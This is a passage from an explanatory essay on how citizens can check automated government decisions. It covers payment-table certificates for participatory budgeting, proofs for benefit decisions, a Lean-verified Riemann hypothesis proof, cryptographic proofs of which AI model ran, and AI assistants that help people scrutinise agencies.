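With thousands of voters, this is extremely hard to do by hand. It can also behave oddly, and Boehmer notes that a rejected project might win funding if one of its supporters didn't vote. But nobody has to run the rule to check the outcome, because the city can publish who paid for what:

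| | Pays for A | Pays for B | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of voters 1–6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of voters 7–10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 0 |

A citizen then needs to confirm only that:

- nobody pays more than 10;
- people pay only for projects they backed;
- the payments for each funded project add up to its cost;
- the supporters of a rejected project don't have enough left to pay for it.

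No such table exists for A and C. Together they cost 100, and their supporters have only 60.

However, the table doesn't prove that the city followed its rule. If the tie had gone to C, its supporters would have paid about 6.67 each and kept 20 between them, too little for A. The city would then have funded B and C, and the table for that result would have been equally valid. An official who preferred C could break the tie in its favor, so the city has to announce how it breaks ties before anyone votes. The table also doesn't show whether sharing the money this way is fairer than letting the majority decide.

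In a real city the table would have thousands of lines. A resident could still add up one project's column in a spreadsheet, and a voter could check her own line. The city would have to replace names with codes, since each line reveals how someone voted. But then outsiders couldn't tell whether the city had invented some of the voters, and a voter could sell her vote by showing the buyer her code. The encrypted receipts in cryptographic voting prevent this kind of vote selling.

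### Certificates for benefit decisions

For the Danish benefit, a certificate could list the hours the tool counted, with dates and employers, next to the 225-hour threshold. The claimant could then check the list against her payslips and add up the hours.

Refusals need longer certificates than approvals. A Spanish household can qualify for the electricity discount in several ways, so BOSCO would only have to name one condition that the household meets to justify an approval. For a refusal, it would have to list every condition with the fact that rules it out. That might take a page instead of a line, but a layperson could follow each item.

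Where the law fixes the answer, checking the result seems the easiest way to let ordinary citizens verify a decision. But only the claimant can do so, because the facts of the case are private.

### A proof that nobody has to read

In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

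It took about a day to establish that the proof was correct. Alpöge had released it in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step against fixed rules of logic. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors, which dozens of people confirmed.
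3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several separately written checkers accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these checkers verified the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the tests with Anthropic's own coding tool, but this hardly matters because anybody can repeat them without it.

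Mathematicians normally face much the same problem as citizens do with audits. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), they can't verify every result they build on, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a Lean proof, they can build on a stranger's work.

Citizens still have to trust the program that checks the proof. A bug could let a false step through, but there are several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, and they would all have to make the same mistake for the step to pass every one. Two of them also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. Those proofs rely on standard set theory, so citizens still have to take a little on trust.

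The first condition is different because a computer can't tell whether a formal statement means what people intended. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that state the hypothesis and some related results. In two of the related statements, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would allow exceptions that make the statement false. Experts had vetted the wording of the hypothesis itself. Loeffler and Stoll had described a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof.

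A benefits agency could similarly prove that its software follows a formal version of the law. Experts would then have to compare that version with the statute, but they wouldn't have to read the program. This would catch coding errors like the Danish one. It wouldn't have helped with Robodebt, where the agency could have proved that the software averaged people's earnings exactly as specified, even though the specification was unlawful.

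A patient layperson could download and run a checker without knowing any number theory, but couldn't judge whether the twenty lines are right. Most people would find a formal benefits rule easier to read than a statement about prime numbers, especially with a plain-language version beside it. They would still depend on someone else to confirm that the two versions match.

### Proving which model ran

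A claimant may also want to know whether the model that an auditor approved is the one that assessed her. Asking 200 volunteers for their letters gives only a statistical answer. Cryptography can give an answer for each decision:

1. The agency publishes a commitment, which is a short string calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can feasibly find a different model that produces the same string.
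2. When the model assesses a claim, the agency's computer also produces a proof that the committed model, given these data, produces this output.
3. Anyone with the data, the output and a checking program can verify the proof without having the model.

This is an advance on the Nedap checksums, because the proof ties the string to the output.

Checking a calculation can be much quicker than repeating it. To check that 89 × 97 = 8,633, for example, you can add up the digits of each number until one digit remains. 89 becomes 8 and 97 becomes 7. Multiplying those gives 56, which becomes 2, and 8,633 also becomes 2, so the answer passes. A random wrong answer fails this test about eight times in nine. Cryptographic proofs apply far stronger tests to billions of steps at once. The tests are chosen at random after the prover has fixed all the numbers, so the prover can't tailor errors to pass them.

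Some of these proofs are "zero-knowledge", meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, your chance of getting this right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. He ends up convinced but never learns which ball is red. Similarly, a company can prove that it ran a model without disclosing the weights.

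Such proofs have recently become practical for fairly large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system called zkLLM. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve that November, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented another the same month and compared the two. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

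| System | Weights in the model | Time to produce a proof | Size of the proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports 71 to 93 times for FlashProve. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at only 6.4 cents. Proofs for a million decisions of that length would cost $64,000, probably much less than having caseworkers recheck even a small share of them.

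The proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware. Sable's whole-number version of its 32-billion-weight model has the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3 percent of the time. An agency would therefore have to use the whole-number version for its decisions and test that version for accuracy.

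Song proposes avoiding the conversion by checking random samples of the original computation. By default, this method tolerates violations in just under half of the generated tokens, so it can catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but not an office that changes "eligible" to "ineligible". FlashProve's default proof covers only one token. For a benefit decision, the proof should cover the whole reply, as Sable's does.

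Even a complete proof that the announced model produced a decision doesn't show that the model is fair. Rotterdam could have attached a valid proof to every score from the model that rated people who struggled with Dutch as riskier. A proof also doesn't show whether the input was accurate. If a clerk enters an income of €1,400 instead of €2,400 and the model refuses the loan, the proof will correctly show that the announced model refused it on those data. It also won't reveal whether an official tried ten other wordings of the question before finding one that produced a refusal.

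The technique is more useful when combined with other checks. An auditor could publish a verdict on the model behind a particular string, and each claimant's letter could include a proof that this model had assessed her. For simple rules, a zero-knowledge proof might even allow a kind of public check on private files. The agency would commit to all its claimants' records and prove that every payment follows from them under the published rule. Each claimant would confirm that her own record was right, and any citizen could check the proof without seeing anyone's wages. Like cryptographic voting, this would depend on programs that few people can examine.

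### Where no test of a right answer exists

All these methods need a test that people accept before they see the result. No such test exists for whether a burglar should get four years in prison or six. A certificate could show that the sentence is within the legal range, that the judge counted the previous convictions correctly, and that the judge deducted time already served. These checks are worthwhile, but either sentence could pass them.

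Child protection has the same problem. If a model estimates a 15 percent risk that a child will come to serious harm at home, and social workers remove her, nobody finds out whether she would have been harmed. People would also disagree about whether a 15 percent risk justifies taking a child from her parents, even if the estimate were perfect.

Caputo distinguishes routine decisions, which apply fairly definite criteria, from choices between values such as privacy and security, which science can't settle. AI can help most with routine decisions. When it is used to choose between values, the danger is "values laundering", where a political choice passes for a technical result. A cryptographic proof could add to that danger, because an official could truthfully say that mathematicians had verified the output. People need a chance to argue about how much weight each value gets, and a proof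 can't replace that.

### Citizens with their own AI

In the article proposing that courts defer to audits, Caputo also suggests using AI to help ordinary people examine what agencies do. One American air quality rule, which changed a single number, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page introduction. Caputo imagines a chatbot that tells people how such a proposal would affect them, links each statement to the official record and helps them write an objection that the agency has to answer. In benefit cases, AI could tell claimants what evidence is missing, when the deadline is and how to appeal.

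Caputo is optimistic because checking a result generally takes less work than producing it. He also sees risks, including that an agency could design its chatbot to stress a proposal's benefits and play down its drawbacks. The law could require the chatbot to present credible alternatives, and an independent body could check a sample of its answers. People who use their own AI assistants avoid that risk, but those with more money will have better assistants.

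In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind for AI laws and policies. It searches 3,653 documents, answers questions about them and links each statement to its source passage, but it doesn't examine individual official decisions. A separate step checks whether the passage supports the statement, but the same language model writes the answers and does the checking. On 356 test questions, the system found on average 83 percent of the relevant passages, compared with 76.5 percent without the checking step.

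The researchers then asked 24 people aged 18 to 24 to explore two AI bills. The participants knew little about either bill but raised useful points after a few minutes with the system. One asked what would happen to certain data after a 60-day retention period, which the bill left unclear. The sources were one click away, but participants rarely used them to check an answer. One praised the citations as a way to cross-check and then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here." The sample is small and young, but voters also rarely check the printouts from ballot-marking devices. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest showing the source passage beside each claim, so that people see it without clicking.

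An assistant restores a lay check mainly when it gives the user something she can confirm herself. If it tells a claimant that the agency counted 140 hours but her payslips show 240, it has found a certificate, which she and an appeal officer can each confirm without trusting the assistant. If it tells her only that the refusal looks correct, she has nothing to confirm and is trusting another machine.

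Suppose that 200 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and that an assistant flags 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the correct ones. It flags 160 refusals correctly and 80 mistakenly, and the claimants can sort out many of these with their own documents. But it also reassures 40 people who should have appealed, some of whom might have appealed without it.

A second assistant would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If each independently misses 20 percent of the wrong refusals, both will miss only 4 percent. But if they learned from similar data, they may miss mostly the same ones, and the agency's own model may make the same mistakes. Lean's checkers are much safer to rely on because they apply fixed rules to a precise statement, while a language model makes a judgement that may depend on how the claimant words the question.

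Still, AI assistants weaken the German court's argument that only specialists can evaluate published source code. If the ministry released BOSCO's code, a Madrid resident with no training could ask one of today's assistants to compare it with the decree and describe a hypothetical household that the program would treat wrongly. She could then check that example against the decree herself. The court also objected that the published program may not be the one in use, and that objection still applies, though proofs of execution could answer it.
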